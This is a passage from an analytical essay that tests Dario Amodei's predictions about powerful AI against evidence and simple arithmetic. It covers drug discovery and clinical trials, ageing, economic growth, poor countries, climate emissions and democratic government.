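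No measure so far shows a threshold, even where AI overtook people. If efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled every three months, AI matched the best human attempts less than four months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency, and the trend did not change as it passed them. The time horizon has started growing faster, and its next few doublings will help to show why. If each takes about 3.6 months, a one-off gain from better training is enough to explain the change, but if the doubling times keep getting shorter, the case for self-improvement becomes much stronger.

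## Disease and ageing, and what intelligence can speed up

The clearest advances of 2026 came in fields where a computer can check an answer quickly, but researchers can find out whether a drug helps people only by giving it to patients and waiting. Tristan Harris remarks in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* that a cure for cancer is one of the most common reasons people give for racing to build superintelligence. The argument for large benefits is strongest in medicine, because almost everyone wants less disease and nobody yet knows what would work against many diseases.

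### What more intelligence is worth

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known version of the argument. It is about "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots and people. A single copy would fall short of most definitions of superintelligence, but the millions together might meet the one used by Genewein and colleagues, who judge a group of copies by its results.

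Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Many serious problems persist partly because skilled thinking is scarce.
2. Powerful AI would make skilled thinking plentiful.
3. Progress would speed up greatly wherever thinking was the scarce input, and elsewhere AI would gradually find ways around the other limits.
4. People would put the results to use.
5. So powerful AI would bring very large benefits within years.

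Premise 3 is the one that needs testing. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force with idle planes gains from hiring another pilot, but one with no spare planes gains nothing. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence and lists five things that limit its marginal return:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
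- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If a forecasting error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and ethics rule out some quick methods, such as testing an unproven drug on people without their consent.
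- **Physical laws.** The limits that physics sets for every machine apply here too.

Amodei expects most of these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time. A clever enough biologist might, for example, invent a test on cells that replaces a year of animal experiments, or build the instrument that collects the missing data.

Medicine also fits premise 4 well. In Amodei's view, new medicines generally come into use once regulators approve them. Nuclear power and supersonic flight, by contrast, worked technically but spread much less than engineers had hoped.

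### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He starts by estimating that more than half of all progress in the field comes from major discoveries, which occur about once a year and are usually new techniques such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR.

Amodei thinks ingenuity limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does. A small number of researchers make them, often more than one each. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. So he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

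Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because people remember the neglected idea that became CRISPR but not the thousands that led nowhere. Some of the 25-year delay may also have come from a lack of tools rather than insight.

Making discoveries ten times as fast doesn't necessarily make progress ten times as fast. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and routine work for the other half, and that AI speeds up only the discoveries. If the two contributions add together independently, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs a discovery and then an equally long stretch of routine work, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei avoids this problem by claiming that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, and by assuming that AI does the routine work too.

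Other forecasts differ in scope and timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could bring a century of progress across technology in general in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction as well as medicines that greatly extend healthy life. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of biology could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, goes further but gives no date. The Center for Humane Technology quotes him as thinking that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI".

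A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei is too cautious because he appears to assume that AI will stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it might go much further. In a footnote, Amodei says he expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because other limits will matter more than intelligence by then. If he is right, a superintelligence would cure diseases only somewhat sooner than the powerful AI he describes.

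His medical predictions are specific, though he says they rest on no rigorous method:

| Condition | Prediction | Main ground for it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | mRNA vaccines and the record of the twentieth century | Fast-evolving resistant strains, and places too poor to benefit |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Death rates already falling about 2% a year | Rare and difficult cancers |
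| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases and cures for most existing patients | Embryo screening and safer gene editing | Conditions that affect cells throughout the body |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by simple means | Better tools for finding the cause | Damage that has already happened |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Drugs, brain measurement and better therapy | Conditions that come from the structure of the brain |
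| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century | Possibly limits that biology sets |

If cancer death rates fall 2% a year, they drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. The 95% fall he predicts would take about 148 years. Compressing a century of progress at the recent pace into fewer years would therefore not be enough, so he must also be counting on AI to improve on the trend.

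### Why faster discovery is not enough

After researchers find a promising molecule, they test it on cells and animals, then on people. In Phase I trials, they look for safe doses in 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, they look for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it.

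Let $D$ be the number of years needed to find a candidate and $C$ the number needed for everything afterwards. If AI makes discovery $k$ times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{D + C}{D/k + C}$$

However large $k$ becomes, $S$ can never exceed $1 + D/C$.

The whole process takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). *AI Meets IPF*, an article by researchers at the drug company Insilico Medicine, puts the industry's average for finding a candidate at 2.5 to 4 years and Insilico's own at 13 months. The combination most favourable to AI is four years of discovery in a total of 12:

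| Change | Discovery | Everything afterwards | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery at Insilico's pace | 13 months | 8 years | 9.1 years | 1.3 |
| Discovery 100 times as fast | 2 weeks | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Later stages twice as fast | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery 100 times as fast, later stages in one year | 2 weeks | 1 year | 1 year | 11.5 |

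If discovery takes 2.5 of 15 years, making it instant speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.2. In the table, halving the time spent on the later stages helps as much as making discovery a hundred times as fast.

Chemists identified zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, in 2020 with the help of machine learning, and the FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Even if finding the compound had taken no time, patients would still have waited about seven years. The pharmacologist David Siderovski told Fortune that drug development has intentional bottlenecks to make sure drugs are safe and effective (*The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025).

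Amodei acknowledges that his argument depends on the last row of the table. He expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, with a few rounds of trial and error. At that pace, ten years would leave time to develop ten drugs in sequence, but only one if each took eight years.

### Shortening the trials

**Drugs that work better.** Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs roughly

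$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each group, where $d$ is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with $d = 0.8$ needs only 25. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months to reach approval, and Amodei thinks two would have been possible.

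However, small trials miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, there is about a 5% chance that anyone in a 50-person trial will have it. The trial would have to treat about 3,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. A strong drug also doesn't make a slow disease progress any faster. The COVID-19 vaccine trials collected results unusually quickly because infections were common and occurred within weeks of vaccination. Zasocitinib still took seven years, despite its very large effect on psoriasis.

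In an essay for the OECD, Szalay expects AI to make drugs fail less often in clinical trials, but not to replace the trials. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues found some support for this in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In Phase I, 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded, well above the historical average, which the FDA puts at about 70%. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual, though the sample was small. At the ordinary rates of about 70% and 40%, about 28 of 100 candidates would get through both phases. Raising the Phase I rate to 85% would increase that to 34, while doubling the Phase II rate to 80% instead would increase it to 56.

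AI has become good at designing molecules that people can safely take, which is the easier half of the problem. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) describes the modelling behind *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review he co-wrote. In the model, equal improvements at different stages of drug development helped most when they raised success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase II. Most AI work happens much earlier, where data are plentiful. Databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market.

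Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, has an explanation that Shaywitz finds largely persuasive. Researchers must work out which mechanism causes a disease, make a drug that acts on it, and find the patients it helps. AI has made the most progress on making drugs, so companies make excellent drugs for the wrong targets. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of the industry's drug-target pairings. Koller thinks nobody understands human biology well enough for even a very clever AI to deduce the cures from existing knowledge.

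Amodei would reply that this treats AI as a tool for analysing data. He has in mind a virtual biologist that also chooses the experiments, invents new measurements and directs people or robots to carry them out. A laboratory that tests four ideas a year, each with a 10% chance of being right, has a 34% chance of at least one success. If better judgement raises each idea's chance of being right to 40%, the laboratory's chance of a success rises to 87% with the same number of experiments. Claude already chooses experiments in AI research more efficiently than the experts recruited for *TasteVal*, though researchers can score those results without waiting for a patient to recover.

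Amodei and Koller disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think medicine needs new measurements of human biology. Amodei expects a shortage of ingenuity to be the main obstacle to getting them, while Koller puts more weight on how expensive and slow it is to measure people. The disagreement will be easier to settle once AI runs whole research programmes in laboratories.

The formula above gives the wait for one drug, but many drugs can be tested in parallel. If ten times as many good candidates enter an eight-year process, ten times as many drugs come out eight years later. This holds as long as there are enough patients for the trials. A hundred trials the size of the current Phase III trial for one uncommon lung disease would need 32,000 people with that disease.

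**Simulated biology.** If a computer could predict how a drug would affect a patient, companies could discard the failures before any human trial. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) covers firms that are attempting this. Their customers want to avoid losses like that of Novartis, whose market value fell by $30 billion in 2026 when a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy failed in a late-stage trial. But researchers can trust a simulation only after its predictions have matched many real trials, which take years. Substitute measurements such as blood markers need the same validation. A company that pays to validate a marker also helps its competitors, so Shaywitz sees a role for charities and public funds.

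**Faster approval.** Investors quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) disagree about what still causes delays. Robert Nelsen wants regulatory reform and more biological data. Bijan Salehizadeh fears that AI will help with paperwork but not with the hard part, recruiting and monitoring patients at hundreds of hospitals. AI could certainly draft an application in an afternoon, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept for faster approval, which they could already do today.

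### AI-designed drugs so far

AI's biggest success in biology is still AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle. Shaywitz thinks it was an unusually favourable case because decades of laboratory work had supplied correct answers to learn from and proteins fold in similar ways across species, whereas few questions about patients have either advantage.

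Rentosertib is the clearest test of a drug discovered with AI from the start. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Insilico's software first identified the enzyme TNIK as a target. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software then generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket in it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months.

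The Phase IIa trial, completed in China, randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

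The groups differed by about 119 ml. Combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 ml for that difference, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect on lung capacity. Seven of the 18 patients on this dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the results are encouraging for a trial of that size, but they justify little more than running a larger one.

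That trial began in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, each treated for a year, with main results expected in October 2029. If the results arrive on schedule, Phase III alone will have taken about twice as long as finding the drug.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval in autumn 2026. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, was the closest. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, Chu reports that it also beat Sotyktu, an established drug of the same type, in a direct comparison. But calling it an AI drug overstates AI's role. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against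 a known target, and the company's head of research avoids the label.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. Merck and Moderna announced that a Phase III trial of a personalised cancer treatment met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence and distant spread. AI chooses which features of each patient's tumour to attack, and the patient also takes an existing cancer drug. Primack and Rychlewski count this as a late-stage success for AI in tailoring treatment to individuals, not in developing drugs wholesale. In June researchers announced the first successful human test of an AI-designed vaccine. An asthma antibody optimised with AI is in two Phase III trials of 786 people each, with results due from late 2028. Earlier AI candidates have failed in Phase I and Phase IIa.

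Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II. The review that Shaywitz co-wrote calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". That is a fair verdict on the drugs now in trials, but they come from the AI of several years ago. Compounds chosen in 2020 are almost no guide to what the models of 2026 can do, and it will take years to find out. According to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded, was aiming to start its first human trials only in late 2026.

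### When knowledge is not what is missing

Doctors don't know how to reliably prevent Alzheimer's disease, so better clinics would have no reliable prevention to offer. Unfortunately, AI also tends to learn most slowly about diseases where this kind of knowledge is missing. Koller points out that findings about neurodegenerative disease in animals carry over poorly to people, and that a trial has to follow patients for years as their condition changes.

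Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although effective drugs, treated bed nets and two vaccines already exist. Suppose a drug cures 95% of the patients who take it but reaches only half of those who need it, so that it cures 47.5% of all cases. A perfect drug with the same reach would cure 50%, while getting the existing drug to 90% of patients would cure 85.5%. A new drug could match that gain only if it were also easier to deliver.

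New knowledge would still help against malaria, because the parasite evolves resistance and a vaccine that gave lifelong protection after one dose would need far fewer trained staff. Cheaper discovery might also help. Wellcome notes that it is hard to attract funding for many infectious diseases because their treatments can't command high prices. But AI would have to lower the cost of trials too, or companies would still have little reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay. Amodei accepts that eradicating infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality as well as on science.

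### Ageing

Amodei's prediction of a 150-year lifespan is the most speculative on his list. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and that doubling it again would continue the trend. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, a gain that a society can make only once. If half of a population die at 2 and half at 76, life expectancy is 39. Preventing all the early deaths raises it to 76, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Amodei acknowledges that a second doubling would be biologically different, but trusts the long-run trend anyway.

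Doubling lifespan a second time would be much harder because death rates rise so steeply with age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that an adult's risk of dying grows exponentially, and in modern populations it doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore adds about eight years of life. Adding 75 years this way would require cutting the risk more than 600-fold. Curing diseases one at a time is very unlikely to achieve that, so a lifespan of 150 almost certainly requires slowing ageing itself.

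Animals provide some evidence that longer human lifespans are possible. According to Amodei, existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years, so the human lifespan is not a limit for all animals. It is conjecture that any treatment could extend an adult human's life in the same way. The idea of "escape velocity", that each extension of life would last long enough for science to produce the next, is also conjecture.

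The newest human evidence comes from the Phase IIa trial of rentosertib. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that researchers applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from the levels of certain proteins, and found that the drug may reverse the predicted age. But these patients had a serious lung disease, so their proteins may have changed because their lungs or their inflammation improved, and nobody has shown that they will live longer.

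An ageing clock is useful for testing treatments only if those that lower its reading also affect ageing itself. If a clock counted grey hairs, hair dye would lower a person's estimated age without slowing their ageing. Amodei says perhaps the most important thing ageing research lacks is a marker that drugs can't change without affecting ageing, because it would let researchers test a treatment in months.

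Without such a marker, researchers would have to count deaths, which might not take very long for a powerful drug. If 5,000 people in their late seventies took it, 5,000 took a placebo, and the yearly risk of death was 4%, about 200 people in the placebo group would die in the first year. If the drug halved the risk, only about 100 would die in the other group, and that difference would be far too large for chance to explain. By Gompertz's rule, halving the risk would add about eight years of life. Amodei concedes in a footnote that nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 so quickly, because the first people to reach that age would need decades to get there.

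## Poverty, climate change and peace

Amodei is more confident that AI will cure disease than that it will end poverty, and he is least confident about peace. He argues that intelligence can greatly advance technology, but that economies and governments also depend on what people are willing to do. Poverty, climate change and war persist partly because people have to pay for remedies, build them or give something up, and a better plan doesn't remove those requirements by itself.

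### The argument for explosive growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid technological progress could give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. That would take economic growth far above anything on record. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines "explosive" growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output grows about 14-fold in a decade. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, or 22% a decade.

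The argument that AI could cause such growth goes roughly as follows:

1. Output depends on labour, capital and technology.
2. For most of the last 10,000 years, all three grew along with output. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food, so growth sped up.
3. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer brought extra workers.
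4. Machines that could do all human work would restore the loop, since factories can turn output into more machines.
5. So growth would speed up again, and much faster than before, because building a machine takes less time than raising a child.

Suppose that machines do all the work, that the economy invests 20% of its output, and that 5% of the machines wear out each year. If it takes $v$ dollars of machines to produce a dollar of output a year, the growth rate is

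$$g = \frac{0.20}{v} - 0.05$$

With $v$ at 2.5, growth is only 3%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses these starting values for the present economy. Growth reaches 11% if machines become twice as productive and 30% if they become a little over four times as productive. So for growth to explode, machines must replace workers and also keep getting better or cheaper. The second condition is plausible if AI does the research.

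### The slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation would make growth explode, but they expect this to take a very long time. In their model, production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". A nurse who spends half of each visit on paperwork and half with the patient can see only twice as many patients if the paperwork becomes instant.

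For a whole economy, suppose that the tasks responsible for a share $s$ of all costs become free and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution again, now between tasks and not between thinking and computing power. If half of all costs disappear and $\sigma$ is 0.5, output doubles. The table gives the factor for other cases:

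| What becomes free | Share of costs | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| All but a twentieth | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a $\sigma$ of 0.3. If $\sigma$ were 1, making a single task free would make output infinite, so the dispute about explosive growth is as much about the value of $\sigma$ as about AI.

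The formula probably understates the gains, because it assumes everyone stays in their old job. If people did all the work at first, and those whose tasks became free moved to the remaining tasks, output in the half-and-half case would quadruple. The formula also leaves out new ideas. Research is cognitive work, and an AI that did it well would also find better ways to lay pipes and grow wheat.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

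Their historical estimates are less reliable than their theory. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other forecasts differ even more. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel get 0.7 points by changing some of his assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger's figure is higher because he or she expects automation to come sooner. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026),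 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of the spread to forecasters' assumptions about AI. Forecasters with high estimates assume AGI and self-improvement, while those with low estimates consider only recent models.

No explosion in economic growth was visible in the first half of 2026. In May the journalist Derek Thompson found only average growth in American output. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported initial signs that AI was raising productivity, but only in some sectors.

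Average growth is weak evidence about the long run, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will one day automate everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that never will. It is stronger evidence against the expectation that the AI of 2026 would already have transformed the economy.

If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, a superintelligence that only did desk work would bring a large gain but not explosive growth, which also needs machines that can rewire an old house or look after a confused patient at night. A superintelligence might design such robots much sooner than lesser AI could, but factories would still have to build them in enormous numbers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that harm could come sooner, because an attacker with a powerful AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system,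 while the benefits arrive only once nearly every link is strong.

### Whether poor countries would share in the gains

Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what Amodei calls a "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He points to several East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century.

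He suggests this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take about ten years, or longer if the population kept growing. He also thinks much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start above $12,000, and many start below that.

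The technological half of the scenario has a believable mechanism. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa because people bought them, and better seeds could spread the same way. Some health measures, such as releasing mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from transmitting disease, need only a few central decisions. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

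The other half relies on "AI finance ministers and central bankers" to repeat or improve on East Asia's success. Good advice matters, and Amodei is right that a few decisions, such as promoting exports, made a great difference there. But bad economic policy often benefits the people who make it. A minister who sells import licences to friends usually knows this keeps the country poor, and he could ignore a superintelligent adviser as easily as a human one. An AI could check every government contract for theft, but someone with power would have to want to prosecute the thieves. Amodei describes how corruption and poverty reinforce each other but doesn't explain how AI would break the cycle.

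AI could even prevent poor countries from growing richer the way East Asia did, by using low-wage labour to make cheap goods for export. Low wages would no longer be an advantage if robots in rich countries could make the same goods more cheaply. Amodei acknowledges that automation is a particular problem for countries that haven't yet industrialised.

Without deliberate action, the gains will probably go mostly to rich countries at first. The IEA expects AI-driven growth to come mainly from knowledge-intensive services in high-income countries. Advanced economies and China also have most of the world's data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI (IEA, 2025). O'Neill and colleagues add that AI depends on insecure, low-paid data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture most of the value.

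Poor countries could gain a lot and still fall further behind rich ones. If rich countries grew by 10% a year and poor ones by 5%, people in the poor countries would be 63% better off after ten years, but the income gap between the United States and sub-Saharan Africa would widen from about 38-fold to 60-fold. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the aim is to reduce poverty or inequality.

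### The emissions AI could save

The most detailed estimate of AI's benefit to the climate comes from Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*. They studied three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases and compared 2035 with and without extra help from AI. The amounts are in billions of tonnes a year, with other gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide:

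| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | Saving in 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | 1.8 | AI gets up to 20% more power from solar and wind capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | Substitutes take 18% to 50% of the market, and not 8% to 14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | More shared journeys and cheaper electric cars |
| Total | 27.2 | 3.2 to 5.4 | |

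More than half of the highest total comes from people replacing meat and dairy with substitutes. AI could plausibly find proteins with a better taste and texture, but the highest figure also assumes that substitutes in every category cost no more than the products they replace. It is much less plausible that up to half the market would switch within about ten years, given how attached people are to their food.

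Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be with and without AI, on a five-point scale. They converted the ratings into market shares using S-shaped curves based on how earlier technologies spread. The estimate of AI's contribution therefore depends largely on judgements about how much it would improve each rating. The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, and any help that AI gives to polluting industries.

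The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates a smaller saving of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. It covers existing uses of AI, such as smarter heating controls that save around 10% of a building's energy and driving advice that saves 5% to 10% of a vehicle's, and excludes future breakthroughs. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that the saving equals about 5% of energy-related emissions, which the IEA considers "far smaller than what is needed". The saving requires companies everywhere to adopt the tools, and the IEA sees "no momentum" to ensure this. Self-driving cars could cancel some of the saving by drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

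### The energy AI uses

AI also causes emissions, though less than people often assume. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, including work unrelated to AI. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those that focus on AI used 50% more. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

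Data centres' emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 1% of what the world now emits by burning fuel. The IEA estimates possible savings of four times that amount. Stern and colleagues allow for much higher emissions from data centres, between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tonnes, partly because they assume that electricity stays as dirty as it was in 2022. The savings they estimate are still larger, but those savings might not happen, and data centres are already producing emissions.

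The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If people switched to tasks that need a thousand times as much energy, the increase would cancel out three years of tenfold improvements.

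AI could also raise emissions by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this faster growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Well-documented uses of AI could save energy equal to about 3% of what consumers and businesses use, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. The agency expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than either effect.

If explosive growth raised output by 30% a year, emissions per dollar would have to fall by 23% a year just to keep total emissions level. O'Neill and colleagues think that such growth would probably outweigh any gains in efficiency. That is too pessimistic if the new machines run on clean power, but the argument for explosive growth doesn't establish that they would.

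### Invention, building and politics

Amodei's hope for the climate rests mostly on invention. He expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat until cutting emissions costs so little that many objections to it become irrelevant. Lower prices would help these technologies spread, because people do buy the cheaper option. Much also remains to be developed. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

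Google DeepMind's AI program GNoME has identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might improve batteries or solar cells. Someone still has to make and test each promising material. A superintelligence could help most with this work, by choosing which materials to try, working out why they fail and designing a factory to produce them. Less capable AI can already schedule a power grid or forecast a flood several days ahead.

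Under the laws of thermodynamics, any machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air needs at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy per tonne. Removing a year's emissions from burning fuel, about 35 billion tonnes, would therefore take at least 4,200 terawatt-hours, or 15% of the world's present electricity use. Current machines need more than ten times the minimum, so better designs could use much less energy.

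An invention also has to be built. A cheap fusion reactor, which would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, would still need a site, transformers and power lines. The AI industry shows how slow this can be. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and have better access to AI than anyone, but the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists delays of years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. If software could avoid these delays, the companies would have a strong incentive to use it.

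Existing equipment slows change too. If power stations last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, even a perfect new design would replace only about a quarter of them in its first ten years. Going faster means closing plants that still work, and governments have to decide whether owners, customers or taxpayers bear the loss.

Stern and colleagues expect AI to do little to speed up the adoption of solar and wind power, because both are already so cheap and attractive. But low prices alone haven't attracted investment everywhere. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources, yet it received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023, partly because lenders know little about the risks there and charge more for loans. If lenders shared data on earlier projects, AI could help by estimating those risks, though it can't make governments honour their contracts.

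### Fairer government

Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will advance democracy and peace in the way he expects it to advance health. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and it is good at surveillance and propaganda, among other things. His hopes depend on democracies getting the best AI first.

If they do, Amodei expects greater wealth, better education and better mental health to strengthen democracy. The historical link is real but loose, and he mentions a counterexample. American policymakers expected trade to make China freer as it got richer, and it didn't. He also imagines giving every dissident an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Repressive governments survive partly because citizens who oppose them don't know how many others do. An AI that let people discover this safely could matter a great deal, but he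 simply assumes that dictators couldn't block it, though they control the networks and can search people's phones.

His proposals for existing democracies are more practical. An AI could explain to each person which benefits the law entitles them to and help them apply. It is clear how this would help, and it doesn't need a superintelligence. The main obstacle may be that a government saves money when people don't claim their benefits.

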